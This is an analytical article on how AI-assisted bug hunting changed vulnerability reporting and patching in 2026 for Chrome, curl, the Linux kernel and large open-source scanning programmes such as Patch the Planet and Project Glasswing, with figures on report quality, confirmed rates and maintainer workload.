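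By the autumn, outsiders were finding most of the critical bugs. The first releases of Chrome 155 to 158 fixed 23 critical bugs, and Google found six of them. Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported 13. According to Google's notes, Claude assisted with six of those 13, and the credits for the other seven don't mention how Ge found them. OpenAI's Codex Security reported one, and three other researchers reported one each.

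The share of all bugs that came from outside Google also grew. According to Arghire, Google had paid rewards for five of the outside reports fixed in Chrome 158 and had not yet decided the amounts for 36 more. Those 41 reports are a fifth of the 204 fixes, up from 9% in August. The real share is larger, because the 41 leave out many bugs that Ge reported and Google lists as ineligible for a reward.

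By then Google had been running its own search for months with Gemini and other models, but it had missed or not yet reached serious bugs that other companies found. This is most likely because different models and researchers notice different mistakes. If so, a project gains from having several groups search the same code. Google also keeps finding hundreds of bugs on its own, which supports this explanation, since otherwise the groups would mostly report the same bugs.

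### Faster updates and safer code

In July, Google was testing two security updates a week. It is also researching a way to replace Chrome's background processes one at a time while the browser keeps running, so that most updates would not need a restart. On Macs, where a program can stay open with no windows, Chrome 150 and later versions restart themselves if an update is waiting and no windows are open.

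Google is also trying to prevent whole types of bugs. According to Schäfer, 101 of the 229 bugs in the December update were use-after-free bugs. Most of Chrome is written in C++, which makes such mistakes easy. Google has added protections that make many of them harmless, and hopes that a newer one will stop up to 90% of the use-after-free vulnerabilities in the main part of Chrome's graphics process. It expects the gains from these protections to shrink within a few years, so it is rewriting some of the parts with the most bugs, such as image decoders, in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory mistakes. Google believes AI coding tools could speed up projects like this, which would once have taken years.

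### OSS-Fuzz and CodeMender

Chrome and its related projects rely on more than 2,300 pieces of software from other projects, and about 1,700 of those reach users. Google can't repair all that code itself, and many open-source maintainers have little time for it. Since 2016 Google has offered open-source projects a free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, which has found tens of thousands of bugs. Until 2026, maintainers had to write the fixes themselves. They also had to look after the small programs, called fuzzing targets, that feed generated inputs into their code. In 2023 Google began using AI models to write and improve these targets, which exposed new vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

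Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, announced on 29 July that OSS-Fuzz would now use CodeMender to write patches as well. A bug goes through these steps:

1. **Crash.** OSS-Fuzz finds an input that crashes the project's code, and sends the details of the crash and the surrounding source code to CodeMender.
2. **Cause.** CodeMender tests several explanations in parallel to find the underlying mistake.
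3. **Patch.** It writes a change to the code that is meant to correct that mistake.
4. **Test.** In an isolated environment, the system checks that the patched code compiles, that the input no longer crashes it and that the project's functionality tests still pass.
5. **Human check.** A Google engineer reviews the patch.
6. **Delivery.** OSS-Fuzz attaches the patch to its report to the maintainers.

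Starting from a crash avoids most of the false positives that an AI scanner can produce by reading code, because OSS-Fuzz has already found an input that makes the program fail. The same input provides a first test of the patch. Starting from a crash also saves money, because CodeMender runs only when there is a crash to explain. Kilian and Ingram say that most projects could not afford to have a leading AI model scan a large codebase continuously.

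The method finds only bugs that fuzzing can trigger, so it would probably have missed Chrome's 13-year-old sandbox escape. It patches only memory-safety bugs in C or C++ projects. A patch can also stop a crash without fixing its cause. For example, if a program calculates the length of a file incorrectly and crashes when it uses the result, a patch could add a check at the point of the crash and pass the test while other parts of the program still use the wrong length. Finding the underlying cause is meant to prevent this, and the engineer's review gives a second chance to catch it.

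Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches have taken maintainers more time to review than they were worth. Google therefore checks each project's rules first and sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code. It sends patches automatically to other C and C++ projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz unless they opt out.

The announcement describes a careful process but doesn't give the number of patches Google had delivered or the number maintainers had accepted. The engineers will review patches only during the trial period, after which a maintainer may be the first person to read each one.

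## curl: what a small team saw when it checked every report

The Firefox and Chrome totals count bugs that developers fixed, so they leave out the reports that turned out to be wrong. curl, a program and code library for transferring data over networks, gives a better view of those reports. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles all contain curl. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and leads its development, regularly publishes what became of the vulnerability reports it receives, including the worthless ones.

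curl is also a much smaller operation than a browser. It has about 176,000 lines of code, written in C, and no company owns it. In 2025 its security team had seven members. Stenberg works on curl full time, which is possible because some companies buy support contracts, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it.

### The fall to one report in twenty

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty that paid outside researchers, as Chrome's reward programme does. Researchers sent their reports through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000.

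Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the share of curl's 2024 reports that were confirmed as vulnerabilities at about 15%. By early July 2025, the share for that year was about 5%, according to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*. He later put the figure for the whole year below 5%.

About a fifth of the reports in the first half of 2025 were obvious "AI slop". Leaving these out would have raised the confirmed rate only to about 6%, so most of the other reports were wrong too. Stenberg suspected that AI had produced many of those, but he couldn't prove it. In his *Daniel's week* email of 19 September 2025, he described two reporters who had sent code that week that was supposed to demonstrate a flaw in curl but didn't use curl at all.

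Each bad report still took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects their report, but this hardly deters people who can open a new account. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report and refunding it if the report was sound. He thought this would be hostile for an open project, and curl had no way to handle the payments.

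The curl project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026 and began taking reports on GitHub. Earlier that month it had received seven reports in sixteen hours, some of them about real bugs but none about a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). In a month on GitHub it received eight reports and confirmed one, according to the *Daniel's week* email of 27 February 2026. Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026), and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

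Some AI-assisted work was already good while the slop was at its worst. According to the *Daniel's week* email of 13 December 2025, curl had three vulnerabilities waiting for publication, all found by researchers using AI tools. Two of the six new reports that week were clearly slop.

### Good reports, and more of them

The reports changed as soon as curl returned to HackerOne. By late April the confirmed rate was back to between 15% and 16%, although reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. More of the remaining reports also described real bugs. Stenberg believes almost every reporter now uses AI, because of the reports' wording and because different people send very detailed reports of the same bug.

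Better tools are the most likely cause of the change. Removing the reward may have put off some careless reporters, but it can't explain why the number of reports went up. In an informal poll by Stenberg, maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the web framework Django, said they were seeing the same trend. Slop has become rare at curl, but in mid-August the project banned a reporter whose AI had badly misled him.

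The number of reports kept growing through the spring. On one day in May, curl received 18, as many as in two months of 2024, according to the *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026. By the end of May it averaged more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026). Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were then waiting for the next release, already a record with half the release cycle left.

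### The Mythos scan: five claims and one vulnerability

Anthropic had offered some open-source projects access to Mythos Preview. Stenberg accepted but never got access. Someone who already had the model scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him a report on 6 May. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what happened next.

The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because they described limitations that curl's documentation already explains.

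The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. When he published the full report in July, it had 35 findings, and the maintainers had dealt with all of them, according to the *Daniel's week* email of 3 July 2026. Three percent of the findings led to a confirmed vulnerability. The report did not present most of the 35 as vulnerabilities, so the low share doesn't mean the scan failed.

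Stenberg was glad of the fixes but concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing". Three other AI tools, from the security companies Aisle and ZeroPath and from OpenAI, had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. He saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than these tools. He acknowledged that they had searched when there were easier bugs left to find, and that he could speak only about curl.

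SecurityWeek suggested that the model might have found few vulnerabilities more because few were left in curl than because of the model's limits. Developers have fuzzed curl for years and paid for several outside audits, and the Mythos report predicted that there would be little to find in the most heavily used parts.

The CVEs published later that year count against that explanation. curl had published 188 CVEs when Stenberg wrote about the scan in May, and its later release figures imply a total of about 237 by mid-October, nearly 50 more. A typical curl vulnerability is more than six years old when somebody finds it, so most of those flaws were probably in the code that Mythos Preview searched, and the scan must have missed dozens of them.

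This doesn't show that the model was weak, however. The 50 came from many researchers and several tools over five months, while the scan was a single search. The scan's method was also limited. According to the report, copies of the model read the files in parallel, and a main session then checked each suspected bug by rereading the source code. Mozilla's harness would also have run test cases, and Google's would have searched the same files again. The curl result is best understood as a weak test of the model, and the claim that Mythos Preview was oversold needs a comparison of different tools on the same code with the same effort.

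### The November scan: 45 reports

In late October a curl maintainer, Max Dymond, signed the project up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic regularly searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. The first message arrived on 5 November. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the outcome of the 45 reports that curl received:

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
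| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Backwards: the proposed change would have created the flaw | 1 | 2% |

The first two rows add up to 41 real bugs, or 91% of the batch, so Anthropic could truthfully call its scanner about 90% accurate. A maintainer could also truthfully complain that nearly 90% of its security reports were not about vulnerabilities. The accuracy figure matters more to someone who wants curl to have fewer mistakes, while the maintainer's figure matters more to someone who has to drop other work whenever a possible vulnerability comes in.

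The backwards report is a small part of the total, but a maintainer who applied its suggestion without thinking would have made curl less safe. Stenberg noticed in May that AI tools can often supply a patch for what they find, but the patch is usually not a complete fix.

Other AI searches of curl have also found many real bugs but few vulnerabilities. In March, Stenberg ran one AI tool at its maximum setting and got almost 100 findings. He judged 80% to 90% of them accurate and none terrible (*Daniel's week*, 20 March 2026). In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. The curl team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability by the *Daniel's week* email of 12 June 2026.

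| Batch in 2026 | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on GitHub, February | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| Mythos scan, claimed vulnerabilities only | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Mythos scan, all findings | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1 | 5% |
| OSS-Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 11% |

Most of these batches are too small for a precise rate. One more confirmed report in February would have doubled that month's figure to 25%. The batches also differ in what the senders claimed. A person who reports through HackerOne claims to have found a vulnerability, whereas an engineer who lists 22 issues may just be noting anything that looks wrong.

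Stenberg still considers AI tools far better at this work than older code analysers. They can detect when a comment doesn't match what the code does. They can find places where curl breaks the rules of the network protocols it implements or misuses other people's code libraries. They can also check code written for kinds of computer that the team cannot test on. They have found more vulnerabilities of familiar types, but no new types.

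According to the *Daniel's week* email of 5 June 2026, most of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication were not the memory mistakes that C makes easy. Rewriting curl in a language such as Rust, as Google is doing with parts of Chrome, would therefore have prevented only some of them.

### What the reports cost

When the confirmed rate returned to its old level, finding each vulnerability took less work. On the 2025 figures, each report took the team a combined 1.5 to 12 hours. At a confirmed rate of 5%, the team had to check 20 reports to find one vulnerability, which comes to 30 to 240 hours. At 15.5%, it had to check six or seven, or roughly 10 to 77 hours.

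The team's total workload still grew. Two reports a week, the rate in early 2025, would have taken between 3 and 24 hours. Seven a week would take between 10 and 84. The actual time in 2026 was probably towards the upper end, because the new reports were long and detailed and nobody could dismiss them quickly. For each report that turns out to be real, Stenberg assesses how serious the bug is, writes a patch, works out when it entered the code, writes a public explanation and discusses the bug with the reporter and the rest of the team.

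Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week on curl, and by May he was working more than he ever had. His wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and he worried about his teammates. He wrote that he could have ignored the reports, but the team felt responsible for software it had put into devices all over the world. In June he apologised to other contributors because the security work had kept him from reviewing their proposed changes. He asked companies that use curl to pay for support contracts so that the project could hire more developers, but he did not expect much to change.

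### A month without reports

In June, *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. Anyone who found a flaw would have to wait, even in an emergency, unless they had a paid support contract. The project also delayed its next release by two weeks, to 2 September, to leave time for any backlog.

Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt relief within days of the pause starting. They took holidays, reviewed pending changes and worked on neglected parts of curl. One person sent a vulnerability report to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. No company bought a support contract to keep its access during the pause. He took this to mean that curl's commercial users were not worried, although some may not have known about the pause.

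Before the break, Stenberg learned that organisations that issue CVEs, as curl does, must provide an answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. He decided that another body could step in if necessary, but none had to. He thought it unlikely that attackers gained anything from the pause, but said in August that it was too early to tell.

The maintainers had feared that a month of reports would arrive at once when they started accepting them again. The first came after 30 minutes, but only seven came in the first week, and one of those was a vulnerability, rated low, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* emails of August 2026. The rate stayed low for at least another week. But by early September there was a long queue again, most of it from Aisle, according to the *Daniel's week* email of 5 September 2026. The pause gave the team a rest but did not reduce the number of bugs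 AI tools could find.

### A better product, with few severe flaws

Despite the strain, Stenberg thinks the reports are good for curl. Each real problem reported leads to a fix, so "curl becomes a better product". In May he also took comfort in how minor the flaws were. The team had rated every vulnerability found in the previous few years as low or medium severity, and had last published a high-severity one in October 2023.

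That run ended in the autumn, when the team received a report of what Stenberg called "a rather significant flaw". They rated it high severity, the third such rating since 2021, and brought the next release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October, as Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The other 21 vulnerabilities in that release were less serious. Severe flaws in curl are therefore still rare, but years of fuzzing, several audits and months of AI searches had not removed them all.

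By 17 November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for 2026. In April he had guessed that the year might end with close to 50. The bug bounty had produced 87 in almost seven years.

To cope with these numbers, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October people should report curl flaws they consider low or medium severity as public GitHub issues instead of privately. This should let more people help with the fixes and keep the private channel for serious problems. But attackers can also read the public issues, which may show the details of a flaw for several weeks before a release contains the fix.

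## The Linux kernel: more reports, AI code review and faster updates

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, controls the computer's hardware and keeps programs apart from each other. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, it has grown to over 40 million lines in 35 years, which makes it more than 200 times the size of curl. Thousands of people contribute to subsystems such as networking or memory management, each with its own maintainers and mailing lists. Nobody sees everything that happens in the kernel, whereas a handful of people see every report that reaches curl.

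A Linux fix also goes through more steps than a browser fix before it reaches users. A developer emails a patch to a public mailing list. A subsystem maintainer reviews it and passes it to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what enters the main code. Other maintainers, chiefly Greg Kroah-Hartman and Sasha Levin, copy the fix into older versions that many computers still run. Distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, build, test and release their own kernels from those versions. Users then have to install the update and usually restart their computers. Google controls almost all of these steps for Chrome, but kernel developers control only the early ones, so a fix they merge quickly can still reach users late.

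### More reports, and mostly correct ones

People report serious kernel vulnerabilities to a private mailing list. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle those reports, said in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted on 3 April that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to perhaps ten a week during 2025, and the whole increase was AI slop. From the beginning of 2026 the list received five to ten reports a day. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to help.

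Kroah-Hartman noticed the same improvement. In March he said that AI could already produce dozens of usable patches for simple error-handling mistakes, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*. Good reports replaced slop at curl in the same months.

Even correct bug reports can be sent to the wrong list. On 26 April, Tarreau (2026) proposed changes to the kernel's reporting instructions because the security team was handling far more messages than it needed to. Two weeks later, Tarreau explained in another proposal that people were using automated tools to find bugs throughout the kernel and reporting them as security issues, although most were ordinary bugs. The security list is for bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users on correctly configured systems.

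By November the team had rewritten the instructions to put more of the work on reporters (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). A report must name the exact affected versions and include a reproducer, or test case. If an AI tool can't produce a working one, maintainers will doubt the report. First-time reporters must send one report and wait for confirmation that it is in good shape before sending more (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*). Maintainers will probably drop a report if the reporter leaves their questions unanswered for more than seven days.

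### How many more fixes

On 8 December, Kroah-Hartman posted a slide comparing the kernel's work in 2025 and 2026. The first three rows below come from that slide and the fourth from the kernel's CVE records, both as reported in Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026). The last row follows from Tarreau's figures.

| Measure | 2026 compared with 2025 |
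|---|---|
| Changes accepted into the kernel | 1.4 times |
| Bug fixes | 3 times |
| Security fixes | 6 times |
| CVEs | about 3.7 times |
| Reports to the security list, early 2026 | 3.5 to 7 times |

Bug fixes grew much faster than other work and now make up roughly twice the share of all changes that they did in 2025. Kroah-Hartman did not define "security fix" or explain which versions of the code he counted, so the CVE figure, which outsiders can check, is safer to rely on. Neither figure is an estimate of AI's contribution. The link to AI comes from the news site Phoronix and from maintainers' accounts of what they receive.

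CVEs mean something different here than in Firefox or Chrome, because the kernel project assigns its own to almost any bug that could affect a running system, reasoning that almost any such bug might be a vulnerability. Kroah-Hartman counted about 500 CVEs per release through much of the Linux 6 series, more than 1,000 for Linux 7.0 and more than 1,500 for Linux 7.2. Tom's Hardware reported that many of the recent AI findings were low-priority bugs in obscure drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate particular devices. Other findings are better supported, such as some kernel vulnerabilities that researchers found with AI-assisted code analysis and Intel's security staff confirmed.

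Deleting a little-used driver can be the easiest way to deal with its bugs. Rudra mentions that Kroah-Hartman removed a driver called vme_user in response to bug reports from language models.

### Several people finding the same bug

Tarreau also described something in April that the security team had never seen before 2026. Every day, two people were reporting the same bug after finding it with the same or slightly different tools. This is likely when many people give similar models the same public code. It adds to the work of triage. (Researchers can also use the rate of duplicates to estimate how many bugs remain.)

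Duplicate reports also weaken the case for keeping a bug secret while developers fix it. Security researchers usually agree to an embargo, during which only the people working on the fix know about the vulnerability. This protects users if nobody else is likely to find the bug in the meantime. But when two researchers find the same bug on the same day, an attacker with the same tools may well have found it too.

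An embargo failed in this way in May 2026. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had reported Dirty Frag, a flaw that lets an ordinary user of a Linux computer take full control of it. Kim planned to fix the bug in public code while only a closed group knew how serious it was. Somebody else then published a closely related flaw, Copy Fail 2, and the details of Dirty Frag came out early. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* treated this as two people finding the same bug independently, but the second person may instead have worked out the flaw from Kim's public fix, and either possibility is a problem for embargoes.

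Dirty Frag appeared within weeks of Copy Fail, another severe flaw of the same type, and a third, Fragnesia, had appeared by 23 May. According to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, an opinion piece by Vaughan-Nichols (2026), Igor Seletskiy, who runs the Linux company CloudLinux, said that one or two such flaws a year had been typical. The kernel's rising totals therefore include some very dangerous bugs among the many trivial ones.

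Under the rewritten rules, reporters have to treat any bug they found with AI as public from the start. They post the fix and a description on the open mailing lists, leave out how to exploit the bug, and send the reproducer to the maintainers privately. Other bugs can usually be kept secret for no more than seven days. The security team reasons that bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers", so secrecy would protect nobody. Fixes posted publicly also go through automated tests and an AI reviewer before anyone merges them. Rudra points out that fixes handed over privately skip those checks.

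The reasoning is sound for bugs that are easy for current models to find. It is weaker for the rest, because a public fix alerts attackers who had not been looking, and the patch gap gives them time to exploit the bug. The team has not published the share of AI-found bugs that are reported more than once, so it's hard to know how often the new rule exposes a bug that would otherwise have stayed secret.

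### Sashiko, the AI reviewer

Developers use AI to find old bugs in the kernel and to check new patches before they enter the code. The best-known tool for checking patches, Sashiko, began at Google and now belongs to the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supports Linux. Its main developer, Roman Gushchin, announced it on 17 March 2026 (Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*).

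Sashiko reads every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. It reviews each one in stages that imitate a team of specialists. According to its developers, the stages cover areas such as the overall design, security, the use of memory and other resources, and what happens when several parts of the kernel run at once. The kernel developer Chris Mason started the instructions that Sashiko gives the model, which include separate guidance for individual subsystems. At launch, Sashiko used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google paid for the computing.

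Gushchin tested Sashiko on bugs that human reviewers had missed. When kernel developers fix a bug, they usually add a "Fixes:" tag naming the earlier change that caused it, so a tester can give Sashiko that change and see whether it finds the bug. In an unfiltered set of 1,000 recent bugs with these tags, Sashiko found 53%, up from the low thirties a couple of months earlier. Gushchin doubted that any reviewer could reach 100%, because some bugs, such as certain performance problems, are almost impossible to see by reading the code.

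Sashiko's developers suggest in its documentation that this result is in some sense already above the human level, since human reviewers missed all 1,000 bugs. The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers because the test set excludes the bugs they caught. The result does show that adding Sashiko to human review could have stopped about half of the bugs that were getting through, if developers had acted on its comments.

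Nobody has measured false positives as carefully. The developers estimate the rate at "well within 20% range", with most of the false positives in a grey zone, but they base this on a limited number of manually checked reviews. Results also vary between runs.

A reader of the Linux news site LWN raised a more serious problem with the 53% figure, which relies on the assumption that wrong comments do no harm because developers will ignore them (iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*). If a wrong comment is convincing, the developer may change correct code and create a bug. A tool could then catch half of the existing bugs and still make the kernel worse. Developers' experience so far doesn't suggest that this happens often. The basic test would be simple, comparing how many later fixes patches need with and without Sashiko's reviews.

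### What maintainers think of it

Many kernel developers find the AI reviews useful. Paolo Bonzini, a kernel maintainer, received six worthwhile suggestions on one set of patches, a few of which pointed out small bugs (pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*). Most developers he had talked to found the rate of false positives acceptable. He compared wrong comments to questions from a human reviewer.

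The developers of ext4, a widely used system for storing files, ran a trial in which only the patch's author and the maintainer received Sashiko's reviews. They were satisfied enough to ask for the reviews to be copied to their public mailing list, as one of them explained in *Re: Stop false review statements* (2026). This is better evidence than the estimate from Sashiko's developers, because the ext4 developers had to spend time on the reviews they were judging.

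In March, the lead memory-management maintainer, Andrew Morton, proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's feedback. Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers objected (LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*). Stoakes was open to the tool itself, however. In his first reaction, quoted in a message from Gushchin, he planned to fix bugs that Sashiko had found in his own patches and expected it to get much better.

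Requiring authors to answer Sashiko's comments would burden them even if most of the comments were right. Brian Exelbierd examined Sashiko's reviews after this dispute and found that most kept to the code the author had changed, but the others often had several comments about code elsewhere (LWN's *Exelbierd*). An author who sent a small clean-up could then have to respond to reports of several old bugs that somebody else had introduced.

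In July, Torvalds wrote that Linux is "not one of those anti-AI projects" and that AI is clearly useful (Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*).

### Patches that need a reviewer

The kernel is short of people to check code. Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, argue that code review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects, and that better coding agents don't speed them up on their own. Events in the networking subsystem support this. Its maintainer Jakub Kicinski wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed," and estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches for one release were low-priority fixes, clean-ups and clarifications that came from AI.

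In November, Stoakes stepped back from reviewing memory-management patches. He said AI slop made up about half of what he saw, "if not more" (Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*). When a reviewer leaves, the project loses years of knowledge, and Sashiko can't replace someone who can decide whether the kernel needs a change at all.

That same week, Torvalds was more encouraged by the progress as AI-assisted fixes became normal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). He pointed to BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, where AI had produced more fixes than bug reports (Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*). A report that comes with a fix saves the maintainer from writing one, but somebody still has to review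 the fix. BPF is also only one subsystem and has experienced maintainers, so its results are weak evidence about subsystems whose reviewers are already short of time.

### Ubuntu's two-week cycle

More fixes in the main code also mean more work for distributions. In September 2026 Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu distribution, announced that it would release kernel updates every two weeks.

Canonical had changed its schedule for a similar reason in August 2023. It had been releasing kernel updates every three weeks, but Ubuntu's kernel team explained that urgent CVEs kept interrupting the work and delaying everything else. Canonical then moved to a four-week cycle for ordinary fixes, with extra two-week cycles for CVEs rated high or critical. The latest change therefore matters most for less severe fixes, which no longer have to wait for the four-week update.

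Canonical gave two reasons, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026): AI has turned the search for bugs into a "highly automated engine", and the kernel project now assigns CVEs to thousands of bugs. The second has nothing to do with AI. Many of Canonical's customers probably have to deal with every CVE that affects their systems, so assigning CVEs this freely creates demand for updates even when a bug is harmless.

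Two weeks is still a long time if attackers already know about a bug, so Canonical aims to give users a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a vulnerability becoming public. It had done this for Copy Fail in May. According to Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026), it started a security cycle early and meanwhile sent out an update that switched off the vulnerable part of the kernel.

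### Whether the fixes hold up

No kernel maintainer appears to have published how many fixes for AI-found bugs caused regressions, or how many were later reverted. Counting them is also becoming harder, because by October the project had stopped requiring developers to tag changes they made with AI's help (Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*).

Researchers could partly get around this problem by using the "Fixes:" tags. They could work out what share of the fixes from 2025 and 2026 were later tagged as the cause of a new bug. If that share had risen, the likely reasons would be worse patches or hurried reviews. They would have to wait some months for a fair comparison, because bugs in recent changes have had less time to be found.

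Even if the error rate stayed the same, with three times as many bug fixes as in 2025 the kernel would get about three times as many faulty ones. These would reach Ubuntu users on a schedule that leaves less time for testing each update.

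## Programmes that scan many open-source projects at once

Firefox, Chrome, curl and the Linux kernel all have experienced people handling their security reports. Most open-source projects don't, and during 2026 several AI and security companies began searching large numbers of them at once. These companies don't control the code, so their totals show how many reported bugs get fixed when someone else has to write or accept the fix.

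### Patch the Planet

Trail of Bits, the security company that listed 22 issues in curl in June, started Patch the Planet with OpenAI that month. Dozens of its engineers use models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to search open-source projects. They check what the models find and often write the patches themselves.

The models do more than read code. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes a case in which engineers asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to find remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library, without telling it how. The model set up a complete fuzzing system in under a day, which Trail of Bits estimates would have taken one of its experts two to three weeks. The engineers also used OpenAI's tools to compare cryptography libraries that implement the same standards. If two of these libraries treat the same input differently, at least one probably has a bug.

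In the first week, Trail of Bits opened 64 pull requests across 19 projects, and maintainers had merged 37 of them by the time it published its account. Some of the merged changes added tests, security checks or features that maintainers had been meaning to write, rather than fixing bugs. The company also reported bugs privately, and the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, wrote and merged fixes for eight of them within hours.

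By August the programme covered 70 codebases. On its dashboard, Trail of Bits listed 2,036 "potential bugs reported":

| Stage | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fix merged | 466 | 23% |
| Fix written but not yet accepted | 213 | 10% |
| Reported or confirmed, no fix yet | 1,357 | 67% |

The three groups add up to the total, so they don't overlap. The total includes reports closed during triage, which must be among the 1,357. The merged share therefore understates how often projects fixed real bugs. If a third of the 1,357 were mistakes or duplicates, for example, projects would have merged fixes for 29% of the remaining reports in the total.

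But many of the entries are minor. They range from memory overflows in the media software GPAC, rated high, to a link on python.org's error page that could lead to another site. At least 21 are for curl, whose team had accepted only one of the company's issues as a vulnerability by mid-June. Dozens more describe malformed network traffic that stops the Python tool Scapy from recording, and some of their titles are almost identical, so a single mistake may appear several times.

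Trail of Bits concluded that finding bugs is "now the easy part" and that most of the effort goes into confirming them, rating their severity correctly and writing patches that maintainers will accept. The company also found that models rate every bug critical unless given guidance, and that one cryptography project's security documentation sharply reduced false positives. This supports Google's decision to have Chrome's developers write similar documentation.

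### Project Glasswing and the "500 zero-days"

Anthropic's search of open-source software began earlier and is much larger. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the company announced that the model had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source libraries. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), an Anthropic employee or an outside researcher had validated each one.

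Anthropic described three of the flaws, in the document program Ghostscript, the smart-card software OpenSC and the image tool CGIF. Fuzzing and manual analysis had found nothing in Ghostscript, so Claude read the history of changes to the program's code, found a flaw and then looked for similar mistakes elsewhere. These examples showed what the model could do, but readers had to trust Anthropic about the other 500 or so.

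On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for bugs. The company also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found over ten thousand vulnerabilities rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

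By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Nearly all of these must be in the partners' own code, because Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that month that people had reviewed about 6,000 open-source findings. Outsiders can check very few of the 129,000 flaws, and the total doesn't show how many were fixed.

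### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The open-source figures are more informative because Anthropic publishes a count for each stage. The table compares the totals from May with those that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
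| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports that led to a patch doubled, but seven in eight reported bugs still had no known fix. Anthropic calls reported bugs "disclosed". Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that this means only that the company has told the maintainers, so the details may not be public.

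Anthropic sends some candidate bugs to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the bug, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. It sends others straight to the maintainers without that check, sometimes because they asked for every candidate. By November, 1,862 reports had gone through the firms and 3,225 had gone directly to maintainers.

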